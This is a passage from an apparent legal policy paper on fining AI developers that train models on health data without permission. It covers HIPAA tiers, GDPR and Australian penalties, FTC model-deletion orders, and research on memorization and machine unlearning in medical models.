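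Another objection is that the formula lets a developer pay instead of asking permission. If the chats are worth $80 million to the company and the harm is $50 million, the violation is still worthwhile under the formula. That approach makes sense for accidents, which nobody can avoid completely, but a chatbot company can ask its users. A legislature that wants companies to ask should aim to take away the gain from not asking. Australia now allows this for serious privacy breaches by companies. Since December 2022, the maximum penalty has been A$50 million, three times the benefit the company obtained, or 30% of its adjusted turnover for the period, whichever is greatest.

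The benefit of one dataset is hard to measure when a model was trained on thousands. An agency could estimate it from what the developer would have paid to license similar data, though health chats may have no market price.

Critics of large fines also worry that they will deter useful research. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken penalties discourage worthwhile activities. Suppose a university lab lawfully trains a model on a million patient records to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the agency investigates one such project in ten and wrongly finds a violation in one investigation in 20, the lab faces a 0.5% chance of a $200 million fine. The expected cost is $1 million, which could exceed the project's whole budget. The lab might drop the project, and a hospital might refuse to share records.

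This is a good reason to reserve the highest amounts for willful neglect and to let researchers ask the agency in advance whether a project is lawful. It is a weaker reason for a low cap on every tier, since a careful lab is unlikely to be found willfully neglectful, and a low cap would also protect companies that never asked their users for permission.

### Australian Clinical Labs

An Australian court has set a penalty for health data without an overall cap. Australian Clinical Labs, one of the country's largest private pathology businesses, bought the assets of a smaller company, Medlab, in December 2021. Medlab's computers had weak login checks, no file encryption and a server that Microsoft no longer supported. Hackers attacked them within about two months of the purchase. The hackers stole data on more than 223,000 people, including health information and passport numbers, and published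 it on the dark web.

In October 2025, Justice Halley of the Federal Court of Australia ruled on the penalty in *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025). He counted one violation for each person because Australia's Privacy Act aims mainly to protect individuals. Each violation carried a maximum penalty of A$2.22 million under the rules in force at the time of the attack, so the theoretical maximum for the poor security was A$495 billion.

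The company paid A$4.2 million for those 223,000 violations, about A$19 a person. It paid another A$800,000 for failing to assess the breach properly and A$800,000 for reporting it late, bringing the total to A$5.8 million. The regulator and the company had agreed on these amounts, and the judge only had to decide whether they fell within an acceptable range.

He found it a close question whether A$5.8 million was enough. The company was large, its senior managers had been involved, and the stolen information was sensitive. On those facts alone, he wrote, the penalty would seem "manifestly inadequate". He accepted it because the company had not broken the law deliberately, had gained nothing from the violations, had cooperated and had apologized, and because all 223,000 violations came from a single course of conduct.

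The penalty was about 0.6% of the company's A$995.6 million revenue in the year of the attack. It was also much larger than a HIPAA fine for the disclosure would have been. If OCR had treated the disclosure as ordinary carelessness, the 2019 notice would have capped that part of the fine at $146,053.

However, the count of 223,000 had little effect on the result. The company paid 36% of the maximum for each of the two single violations, but less than 0.001% of the maximum for the other 223,000 combined. A maximum of A$495 billion gives a court no guidance, so the penalty came from negotiation and the judge's sense of proportion. A developer that used a million people's chats could not have predicted its penalty from this case, but could quickly calculate it under HIPAA.

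### Fines as a share of turnover

European law bases the maximum fine on the company's size, which mostly removes the need to count violations. Under the GDPR, the maximum for using health data without a legal ground is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover (total sales), whichever is higher. For failures such as poor security, the figures are €10 million and 2%.

Regulators consider how many people a violation affected, but they do not multiply the penalty by that number. If linked acts break several provisions, the total penalty may not exceed the maximum for the most serious violation, whereas HIPAA would apply a separate cap to each provision.

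The EU's AI Act works the same way. Fines can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned uses of AI, and 3% or €15 million for most other violations, including violations by providers of general-purpose models. But few of the act's rules concern personal data, so a European regulator would handle the chatbot example mainly under the GDPR.

For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, a 4% maximum is $400 million, which is more than the $200 million that the formula gives. The company can't lower the maximum by moving its training work into a small subsidiary, because the EU's top court held in Deutsche Wohnen that the calculation must use the turnover of the whole economic unit.

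Turnover is still a crude measure. It bears no relation to harm, and it treats a supermarket chain with thin margins like a software company with the same sales. The "whichever is higher" rule is hard on small companies, since a startup with $5 million in sales still faces a €20 million maximum. In most cases the AI Act instead uses the lower figure for small companies. Turnover can also understate a young developer's resources, because a company with low sales may have billions of dollars from investors.

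A high maximum fine does not guarantee that companies pay. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of those cases were minor complaints, and regulators never hear of some violations, so 1.3% is not the chance that a serious violator pays. If it were, the formula would put the fine for the million users at about $3.8 billion.

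PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) puts the GDPR fines announced since 2018 at €7.1 billion and reports that courts have annulled, or companies are still contesting, nearly 40% of that amount. The largest recent loss was a €746 million fine on Amazon. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but annulled the fine because the regulator had not assessed whether the company was negligent.

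### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Days after the Amazon ruling, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. The court's reasons were unrelated to the amount. According to the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had begun to train the models behind ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis for using people's data. It also alleged that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach in March 2023, explain its practices clearly, check users' ages and run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

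OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the period, which implies Italian revenue of less than €1 million. The GDPR's maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so this did not make the fine unlawful, but a fine can look very different depending on which sales one counts. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) also questioned the amount, which was close to the €20 million penalty on Clearview AI, a company that built a facial recognition database. The commentator nevertheless thought the findings against OpenAI were hard to dispute.

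OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, including the size of the fine. In March 2025 the court suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole order on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction.

Under the GDPR, one lead authority handles a company's cross-border cases, usually the authority in the country of its main European base. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. In February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. Italy's Garante had opened its formal case a month earlier and argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete. The court disagreed and held that because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should have passed the case to Ireland.

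The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether €15 million was the right amount. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations (*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order*, 2026). The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga are less sure, PPC Land reports, because Ireland may have no power over what OpenAI did before it had an Irish base. In that case, they argue, no authority could punish that conduct. As of June, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

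The Garante has fined other companies very different amounts. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for faults that included a poor privacy notice, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. It also fined Meta €805 million over Facebook, according to its notice of the decision, Garante Privacy's *Facebook*. That is about 5,000 times as much under the same statute. The range lets a regulator fit the fine to the company but gives a developer little idea of what fine to expect.

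### HIPAA's financial-condition factor

HIPAA also considers a party's size as part of its financial condition, though in a way that suits hospitals. Under the regulation, OCR may consider, for example, whether financial difficulties affected the party's ability to comply, whether a fine would threaten its ability to provide or pay for health care, and how large it is. The first two factors mostly help small or struggling providers. It makes sense to reduce a fine that would close a town's only clinic, because the closure would leave the town worse off.

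A chatbot company does not usually provide care or pay for it, so the second example would rarely help it. Its lawyers could stretch the example by arguing that millions of people rely on the chatbot for medical questions, or that hospitals depend on the company's software. A drafter should decide in advance whether that kind of reliance counts. The argument might be reasonable for a small firm that makes the only tool for reading a certain kind of scan, but it is much less convincing for a general chatbot with several competitors.

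The first example could cause more trouble because AI developers can lose a lot of money for years while investors keep funding them, and a developer could cite its losses to ask for a lower fine. The test should include the cash and other assets a company controls and the money it has raised, as well as its profit.

Size can also count against a company, as it did in the Australian case, where Justice Halley reasoned that a large company needs a larger penalty to take notice. In practice, though, OCR can use size only to reduce a fine, because the annual cap leaves no room to increase the fine for a large developer.

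### Caps that vary with blame and size

A legislature could keep HIPAA's tiers and its per-person count of violations, but replace the fixed cap with a percentage of turnover. Each tier would need its own percentage, because a single one would repeat HIPAA's mistake. Suppose the law charged between $2 and $200 a person, depending on the tier, and capped every fine at 4% of turnover. For a startup with $20 million in turnover, the cap would be $800,000. A violation affecting a million users would reach that cap in all four tiers, so the fine would again be the same regardless of blame.

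The table uses illustrative rates to show how this might work for the million users. The formula gives the top rate of $200 a person when the harm is $50 and the chance of being caught is one in four.

| Culpability tier | Rate per person | Cap, as a share of turnover | Fine with $10 billion in turnover | Fine with $20 million in turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not have known | $2 | 0.25% | $2 million | $50,000 |
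| Reasonable cause | $10 | 0.5% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Willful neglect, corrected | $50 | 1% | $50 million | $200,000 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected | $200 | 4% | $200 million | $800,000 |

The large developer's fine is below the cap in every tier, so it would rise with each additional person. The startup's fine is at the cap in every tier, but it is still 16 times as high for the worst conduct as for an unavoidable mistake.

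Rates this low would produce fines that are too small when a case involves few people. A developer that deliberately trained on 50 people's psychiatric notes would owe only $10,000. The law would therefore need a minimum fine for each case, and HIPAA's current top rate of $73,011 would be a reasonable starting point for willful neglect.

The law would also need a rule for developers with almost no sales. A company can train a large model before it sells anything, so a cap of 4% of turnover could be close to zero. The law could instead apply the 4% to turnover or to the amount the company spent on training and computing that year, whichever is higher. A developer that had spent $500 million would then face a top cap of $20 million even if it had no customers.

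## Correcting a violation inside a trained model

HIPAA cancels or reduces a fine if the party corrects the violation within 30 days, but the rules on eCFR do not define "corrected". Hospitals have mostly managed without a definition because they can often recall a file, close an account or change a setting. But HHS acknowledged in the preamble to its penalty rules that a hospital cannot fully undo an improper disclosure and can only repair the safeguards that failed.

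A violation is harder to correct inside a trained model, because the influence of one patient's record is spread across billions of parameters and a developer cannot simply find and remove it.

### Four meanings of correction

The company in the previous section trained two models on the health chats of a million users without their authorization. It could stop using the chats to train new models but keep the files and go on selling both existing models. It could delete the files too. It could try to remove the chats' influence, so that the models behave as if they had never been trained on them. Or it could destroy the models.

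The table shows what the company would owe under a law that copied HIPAA's tiers and the lower caps from HHS's 2019 notice. The amounts apply if the company broke one provision in one calendar year and acted within 30 days.

| What the company does | What is left | Fine if it was careless | Fine if it was in willful neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops using the chats | The files and both models | $146,053 | $2,190,294 |
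| Also deletes the files | Both models | $0 if the models retain no one's data, otherwise $146,053 | $365,052 if the models retain no one's data, otherwise $2,190,294 |
| Also removes the chats' influence | Two altered or retrained models | $0 if the removal works, otherwise $146,053 | $365,052 if the removal works, otherwise $2,190,294 |
| Destroys the files and the models | Nothing, apart from copies that others hold | $0 | $365,052 |

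These amounts give the company little reason to do more than the minimum. If the violation was due to willful neglect, the company would save about $1.8 million by destroying both models in time. If the models would cost $50 million to replace, keeping them and paying the fine would be cheaper, even if the agency fined the company again every year. Under the previous section's illustrative rates, a company with $10 billion in turnover would save $150 million by destroying the models in time.

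Thirty days is also too short. This company's training took 60 days, so it could not retrain in time even if it started on the day it learned of the violation. HHS can extend the deadline for a careless party, but the third tier allows no extension. A developer in willful neglect that started retraining at once and finished on day 90 would fall in the same tier as one that did nothing.

### What models retain from medical records

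Deleting the files would be enough if the trained model retained nothing about individual patients. Recent studies suggest that whether a model retains such information depends on the kind of records it was trained on.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an open language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at family practices. The notes still contained names, and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as depression or HIV, so this was close to a worst case. The researchers then had the model write notes about particular patients from different amounts of starting information.

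When given only public facts, such as a patient's age and occupation, the model did no better than chance at revealing diagnoses. When it was given what an appointment reminder might show (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the location), 95.9% of its outputs contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens, which are words or pieces of words, copied from the patient's real notes. When it attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time, although only about half of the test patients had had one.

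To check for lucky guesses, the researchers also tested the model on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.82 at identifying patients with HIV among those it had trained on, 0.32 higher than among the others. The copying rate overstates the harm, since 36% of the copied text was boilerplate, such as standard lists of normal findings. The researchers also did not test the model after the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, which might suppress the copying.

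Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a model on 10,000 inpatient records from a Yale hospital system to suggest diagnoses. It reproduced 3,192 identifying details, mostly dates and ages but also 901 names. The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped with the source records and found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed. In a related model, memorization had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. A developer therefore cannot avoid memorization just by stopping training when the model performs best.

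Models trained on coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and tests without any free text, seem to leak much less. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, found that a patient's age alone did not lead such a model to reveal a sensitive diagnosis. The model predicted such diagnoses better when given the first 50 codes of the patient's record, but part of the improvement came from ordinary medical inference. For example, a very low count of certain immune cells suggests HIV in anyone.

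*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on the coded records of 228,508 hospital patients. Given just enough of a record to single out one patient with depression, the model produced that diagnosis in 16.4% of its attempts, compared with 16.8% for patients outside its training data.

The same team trained a second copy of the model on records that each carried a random label, A or B. The label has no medical meaning, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing it. This copy scored 0.549 at recalling the labels, barely above guessing. A model that the researchers deliberately overtrained on just 1,000 patients scored a perfect 1.0, so the test can detect strong memorization. Larger models might still recall more labels, since Li and colleagues found that memorization grows with model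 size.

### The European test for an anonymous model

European regulators have already had to decide whether a model can itself count as personal data. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. But that December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that regulators must judge each model separately. The Irish regulator had requested the Board's opinion.

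Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the risk that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model and the risk that the data could appear in answers to users' questions are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The developer needs documents to support a claim of anonymity.

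If the trained model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training was illegal, though a regulator can still fine the developer for the training. If the model is not anonymous, the illegal training may make later use unlawful too. In HIPAA's terms, a developer with an anonymous model could correct the violation by deleting the files, while any other developer would have to address the model too.

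The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained would almost certainly fail this test, since anyone who found an appointment reminder could use it. The coded-record model might pass, but its low average scores are not enough to show that it would, because the test protects every individual and a low average can hide a few patients whose records the model has memorized.

### Making a model forget

The most reliable way to remove data from a model is to retrain it without that data. This can be cheap if the developer added medical notes in a late stage of training, as Ronaghi and colleagues did, because the developer can return to the version from before that stage. If the records were part of the original web-scale training data, the developer has to start almost from the beginning.

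Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing data's influence on a model from suppressing the model's output. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from naming patients only suppresses output, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) tested shortcuts for making a model forget records, using small models that predict ten common diseases from hospital records. The simplest method, which trains the model to do badly on the records it should forget, cut its accuracy score from 0.60 to about 0.06. SCRUB, another method, kept the score close to that of a model retrained without those records.

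That is weaker evidence of forgetting than it sounds, because the original model already leaked almost nothing on the privacy test, which measured whether an attacker could tell that a record had been in the training data. In one test with 64 deleted records, SCRUB's model became slightly better at diagnosing the patients it was supposed to have forgotten.

Language models that answer questions have done worse. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 8,820 published patient notes, then tried four methods to make it forget between 5% and 25% of the patients. For patients chosen at random, the methods either left most of the information in place or damaged the model so badly that it repeated meaningless text. Even when a model seemed to have forgotten the answers it had trained on, new questions about the same patients could bring out the information.

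Making a model forget some patients can also hurt others. When the researchers had the model forget most of its cancer patients, two of the methods cut its performance on questions about the remaining cancer patients from about 0.83 to 0.37. A hospital using such a model could give worse care to people who never asked for deletion.

Compressing a model can also restore material it had unlearned. Companies often compress models before release by rounding each parameter to 4 bits. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), unlearning may change each parameter by only about a millionth, while the steps used in rounding are more than 800 times as large. Most parameters therefore round to the same value as they would have before unlearning, and the forgotten material returns. The paper cites an earlier finding that compression can restore up to 83% of this material.

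Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found the same problem in models that had passed a compliance audit before compression. Rounding to 8 bits was harmless, but at 4 bits no method they tested achieved all three goals of forgetting well, keeping the model useful and surviving compression. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how further training can also undo unlearning, even when the new data has little to do with the forgotten material. These studies did not use medical records, but compression and further training are routine for medical models too.

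### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has avoided these technical problems by ordering some companies to destroy their models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, kept users' photos after they closed their accounts, and used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The order required Everalbum to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data it had taken without consent, and the models it had built with users' photos or videos.

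World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* supported the requirement to delete the model, because a company that kept it would keep the gains from its misconduct. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

In 2022 the FTC applied the same remedy to health data. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that the company had collected their data without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms built from it. In December 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition cameras had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to destroy the images and the models built with them, and tell third parties to do the same.

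Little is publicly known about compliance, since companies report to the FTC, which does not appear to publish the reports routinely. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, told reporters that it had already released a new model that did not use Ever users' photos. If so, the order was much less of a burden than its wording suggests. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025.

A model is also harder to check for than a file, because a company can rename it or use its outputs to train another model. An order therefore needs to cover models derived from the original and require the company to keep a list of its models and their training data.

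### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC did not order any deletion in its most recent case of this kind, a March 2026 settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos, with location and other data, to an outside company, contrary to its own privacy policy and without contractual limits on their use.

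The FTC's announcement did not name the company that received OkCupid's data. *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, identifies it as Clarifai, a face recognition company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. Clarifai's founder asked for the data in 2014, writing to an OkCupid founder that the app must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data".

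The settlement prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It does not mention models, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai nevertheless told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on April 16 that it had deleted any models trained on the OkCupid photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It had certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos themselves. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long it had used them. The deletion came nearly 12 years after it received the data.

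Reuters notes that the FTC had no authority to fine anyone for these violations. The agency also rarely brings such cases now. Until it sued the telehealth company Hims, Zweifel-Keegan counted OkCupid in *A view from DC* as its only new privacy case under its general consumer protection power in about 18 months.

If a similar case arose under a law modeled on HIPAA, OkCupid could delete its own files and fix its policy within 30 days, then claim to have corrected the violation even though another company was still using the models. The law could make correction depend on what happens to the recipient's copies, as the Rite Aid order partly did. It would also have to impose a duty on the recipient, because OkCupid had no contract that let it demand deletion.

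### Curable violations in Texas

Texas takes a different approach to correction in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, enacted in 2025 and in effect since January 2026. The act bans certain uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm. A legislature could apply its penalty rules to health data, although the act is not a health privacy law.

The state attorney general must notify a company of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the suit if it cures the violation in that time and sends a written statement with supporting documents and any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat. If it does not, the court decides whether the violation was curable. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

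The Texas cure period, unlike HIPAA's, starts only when the attorney general sends the notice, so a company that could easily cure a violation risks little by waiting until it is caught. The Texas rule is still easier to apply, because nobody has to determine what the company knew.

The curable category would work badly for trained models, because a developer could argue that its violation was curable if it could have retrained the model, even though it chose not to. If the court agreed, the developer would pay at most $12,000 for the violation, less than a developer that could not repair the harm would pay. Only the daily penalty would put much pressure on it to act. HIPAA's test of whether the party actually corrected the violation would work better, but Texas's requirement of written proof is worth copying.

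### Defining correction and setting a deadline

A law for developers could keep HIPAA's 30 days for the steps a company can take quickly and allow more time to correct the model. Within 30 days of learning of the violation, the developer would stop using the data, delete the files it has no legal duty to keep, stop offering any model that reproduces records, and notify everyone it had given the data to. It would also file a plan for correcting the model, with dates and tests. The agency could then allow up to six months for retraining and publish the deadline.

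The extension should be open to developers in willful neglect, because they also have models to repair. They would still pay the third-tier fine. A developer that missed a date in its plan would move to the fourth tier. To stop a company from profiting from the model during the six months, the law could impose a daily charge while the model stayed on sale.

The statute should also define when a violation involving a model is corrected. One definition would require the developer to show that:

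- it has deleted the data, and its recipients have done the same;
- it has retrained the model without the data, or an outside tester has found that the model does not reveal it;
- it has fixed the fault that let the data in.

The agency would have to prescribe the test methods, as it would for the separate duty to test. The tester should use the version of the model that customers receive, after any compression, and repeat the test after some further training. Prompts should include what a relative or a receptionist would know about a patient, and the tester should compare the results with those for similar patients outside the training data. Unlearning would count as a correction only if the model passed.

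Developers might reasonably object that no test can prove the data is gone. A law can deal with this by setting a standard, such as the European board's "insignificant" risk, and by having the regulator reopen the case without a new penalty if a better attack later succeeds. Retraining would remain the safe choice for a company that did not want that uncertainty.

### Deletion as a last resort

Developers' main objection to destroying models is that it can be far out of proportion to the violation. If the careful developer described earlier, whose purchased conversations included 300 real ones, had used them in a general model that cost $100 million to train, destroying the model would cost more than $300,000 per real conversation. It would also harm hospitals and patients who rely on the model and had nothing to do with the mistake.

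The objection is much weaker if the developer knowingly misused the data, since a company that keeps a model built on stolen records has profited from the theft. It is also weaker if the developer can revert to an earlier version or was about to replace the model anyway. Developers often release new models within months, so an order to retire the old one at the next release may cost little.

The European board's opinion also treats deletion of the model as a late step. Regulators can fine the company, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it processed illegally. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. A US law could follow the same sequence and have the agency consider how much the developer is to blame, whether the model reveals records, the cost of going back to an earlier version,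 and who depends on the model. It could presume that deletion is warranted when a developer in willful neglect has missed its deadline and the model still reveals patients' data.

An order to destroy a model is far less useful if the developer has already published it for anyone to download. The developer can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but it cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. A developer that plans to publish a model trained on health data should have to show that the model passes the memorization tests before release, because there may be no way to correct the violation afterwards.

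## Choosing the enforcer and the procedure

Because retraining a model is expensive, a developer may be tempted to ignore a violation and hope nobody notices. The law needs an authority that can find violations, prove them and collect the fines. HIPAA gives this work to OCR and sends disputed fines to judges in the same department. A new law could copy that arrangement, or it could rely on the FTC, the states or a new agency and leave contested cases to the courts.

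### What OCR does with its cases

OCR received 30,256 complaints in 2024 and closed 28,228, some of them from earlier years, according to HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. It closed 95% of these without an investigation. Some concerned organizations that HIPAA does not cover, some described conduct that HIPAA allows, and others were filed too late. In a third of the cases it closed, OCR only gave the organization advice.

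OCR also opens compliance reviews without a complaint. It began 730 in 2024, 663 of them because an organization had reported a breach affecting at least 500 people.

| How OCR closed cases in 2024 | Complaints | Compliance reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 17,466 | 0 |
| Advice instead of an investigation | 9,392 | 0 |
| No power over the organization or conduct, after a review | 0 | 20 |
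| Too little evidence of a violation | 704 | 44 |
| Advice after an investigation | 3 | 63 |
| Corrective action | 663, including 9 with a payment | 670, including 13 with a payment |
| Total | 28,228 | 797 |

Most reviews led to a correction, but only about one in 50 of those also led to a payment. This is partly deliberate. King & Spalding's *HHS Enforcement Restructuring Signals Compliance Risks* quotes Melanie Fontes Rainer, a former OCR director, as saying of the office that "its primary objective is voluntary compliance".

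In 2024, 22 organizations paid a total of $9,944,612. OCR imposed penalties on nine of them and settled with the other 13. In a settlement, OCR accepts a percentage of the penalty it could have imposed, according to HHS's *Enforcement Data*. The median payment was about $214,000. The largest, $3 million, came from Solara Medical Supplies, which sells supplies to people with diabetes.

From April 2003 to October 2024, HHS counted 152 cases that ended in a payment, for a total of about $144.9 million. Anthem's $16 million payment in 2018 was the largest, at about a ninth of that total. Its breach exposed the records of nearly 79 million people, so Anthem paid about 20 cents per person.

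Settlements slowed significantly from early 2025, according to Fisher's health law blog post *Record Access Remains an Issue* (2026). Payments have also stayed small. In April 2026 OCR settled four ransomware cases that had affected more than 427,000 people (HHS, 2026), and the four organizations paid just over $1.1 million in all (Physicians Practice, 2026). Jaeger reported in August that the hospital group OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 over another ransomware attack (*OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*, 2026).

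In October, Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania paid $800,000 over a 2023 attack in which hackers posted sensitive clinical photos of patients online. Fisher called this penalty relatively light in *Ransomware Fallout* (2026) and noted that the network had already paid $65 million to settle a class action over the same attack.

The case most like one against an AI company involved MMG Fusion, a Maryland company whose software dental and medical offices use to contact patients. In December 2020 an intruder got into its system and took the details of about 15 million people, which later appeared on the dark web. MMG never told its clients. OCR learned of the breach from a complaint in 2023. In March 2026, after considering the company's finances, OCR settled for $10,000, less than a tenth of a cent per person (HHS 2026).

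OCR is also slow, and by its own account most investigations can take several years. Cascade Eye and Skin Centers, a medical group in Washington State, settled a May 2017 complaint for $250,000 in June 2024. (HHS's report to Congress gives the amount as $2.5 million, but its totals add up only with the smaller figure.) An AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times in seven years, so an order to correct the original would achieve little.

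### Money and audits

Congress gave OCR about $40 million a year in the years up to 2025. The office also enforces civil rights and religious freedom laws in health care, so only part of that money goes to HIPAA. Under the 2009 HITECH Act, OCR may spend the HIPAA payments it collects on further enforcement, and the 2024 payments equaled about a quarter of its budget. This gives OCR a reason to pursue large cases, but the payments vary greatly from year to year.

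OCR's workload has also grown, because since February 2026 it has enforced the privacy rules for substance use treatment records as well. Its director said the office had enough resources for this in 2026, but The HIPAA Journal's *Trump Administration Proposes 12.5% Cut to HHS Budget for FY 2027* described a larger HIPAA budget as increasingly unlikely. *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2027 Budget* (2026), from the health care finance association HFMA, reports that the same proposal would raise funding for an office called Civil Rights and Appeals. That office's name covers more than HIPAA, so the increase would not necessarily pay for more privacy investigators.

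In May 2026 HHS divided OCR into three divisions, including one for health information privacy, data and cybersecurity. The National Law Review's *HHS Restructuring and New Enforcement Signal Increased Focus on Privacy* (2026) describes the change as a sign of greater attention to privacy. A dedicated division should make it easier to hire specialists, but the reorganization alone does not give OCR anyone who can inspect a trained model.

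The HITECH Act requires HHS to audit organizations periodically, even if no one has complained. OCR began no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money, and it issued no subpoenas that year. In November 2024, HHS's inspector general criticized OCR's audits from 2016 and 2017, which covered 207 organizations but checked only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned security, and none concerned physical or technical safeguards such as encryption.

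OCR rejected the inspector general's recommendation that it make sure audited organizations fixed their faults promptly. It replied that HIPAA lets an organization pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan, and that OCR has no power to seek an injunction. Under the same rules, an AI developer could pay the fine and keep its model. A law for developers should let the enforcer ask a court to stop the use of a model or, as a last resort, order its destruction.

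### Violations that nobody reports

OCR mostly learns of violations from patients and from the organizations themselves. This works fairly well when a clinic refuses to hand over a chart, since the patient knows about it. Six of the 22 cases that ended in a payment in 2024 concerned slow access to records. Relying on these reports also works when hackers lock a hospital's computers, because the hospital can't easily hide the attack and must report the breach.

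When a company trains on a million users' chats without permission, the users see nothing unusual, no intruder enters the system, and the company may not consider the training a breach. An enforcer that waited for complaints would miss most of these violations. To catch them, an enforcer would need to inspect training records on its own initiative, hear from employees who know what went into the data, and require developers to report violations they find.

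A legislature could fund inspections by charging large developers an annual fee, as Congress charges drug companies for reviewing new drugs. The fee would provide steadier income than fines, and it would not depend on how many violations the agency found.

### Evidence that fines work

HHS told Congress that its settlements discourage violations, but gave no measurements of deterrence. The 2024 cases give some reason for doubt. In 14 of the 22 that ended in a payment that year, OCR found that the organization had not adequately analyzed its security risks, nearly 20 years after this duty took effect. But OCR chooses its cases and has run a campaign on risk analysis since 2024, so this share doesn't show how common the failure is.

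Economists have better evidence from other fields. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in a 2005 paper that water pollution violations by US pulp and paper mills fell by about two-thirds across a state in the year after a regulator fined one mill there, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Matthew Johnson found a similar effect for workplace safety in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). When the federal safety agency issued a press release about one employer's violations, nearby employers in the same industry improved their compliance as much as they would have after 210 inspections.

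Both studies suggest that a fine can influence companies that were not fined, which supports OCR's practice of announcing every settlement. The effect might be strong among AI developers, since there are few of them and they watch each other closely. However, the mills had to report their discharges every month, so they could expect the regulator to notice a violation. A developer that expects nobody to look at its training data has less reason to worry about a competitor's fine. The evidence therefore supports fines combined with reporting or inspection much more than fines alone.

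### From notice to court

If a case does not settle, OCR sends a notice of proposed determination, which sets out the violations and the fine. The party can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for HHS. OCR must prove the violations, while the party must prove defenses such as timely correction. The losing side can appeal to the Departmental Appeals Board, which is also part of HHS.

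After that, the party can take the case to a federal appeals court. The court decides questions of law but must accept the department's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. No jury hears the case at any stage.

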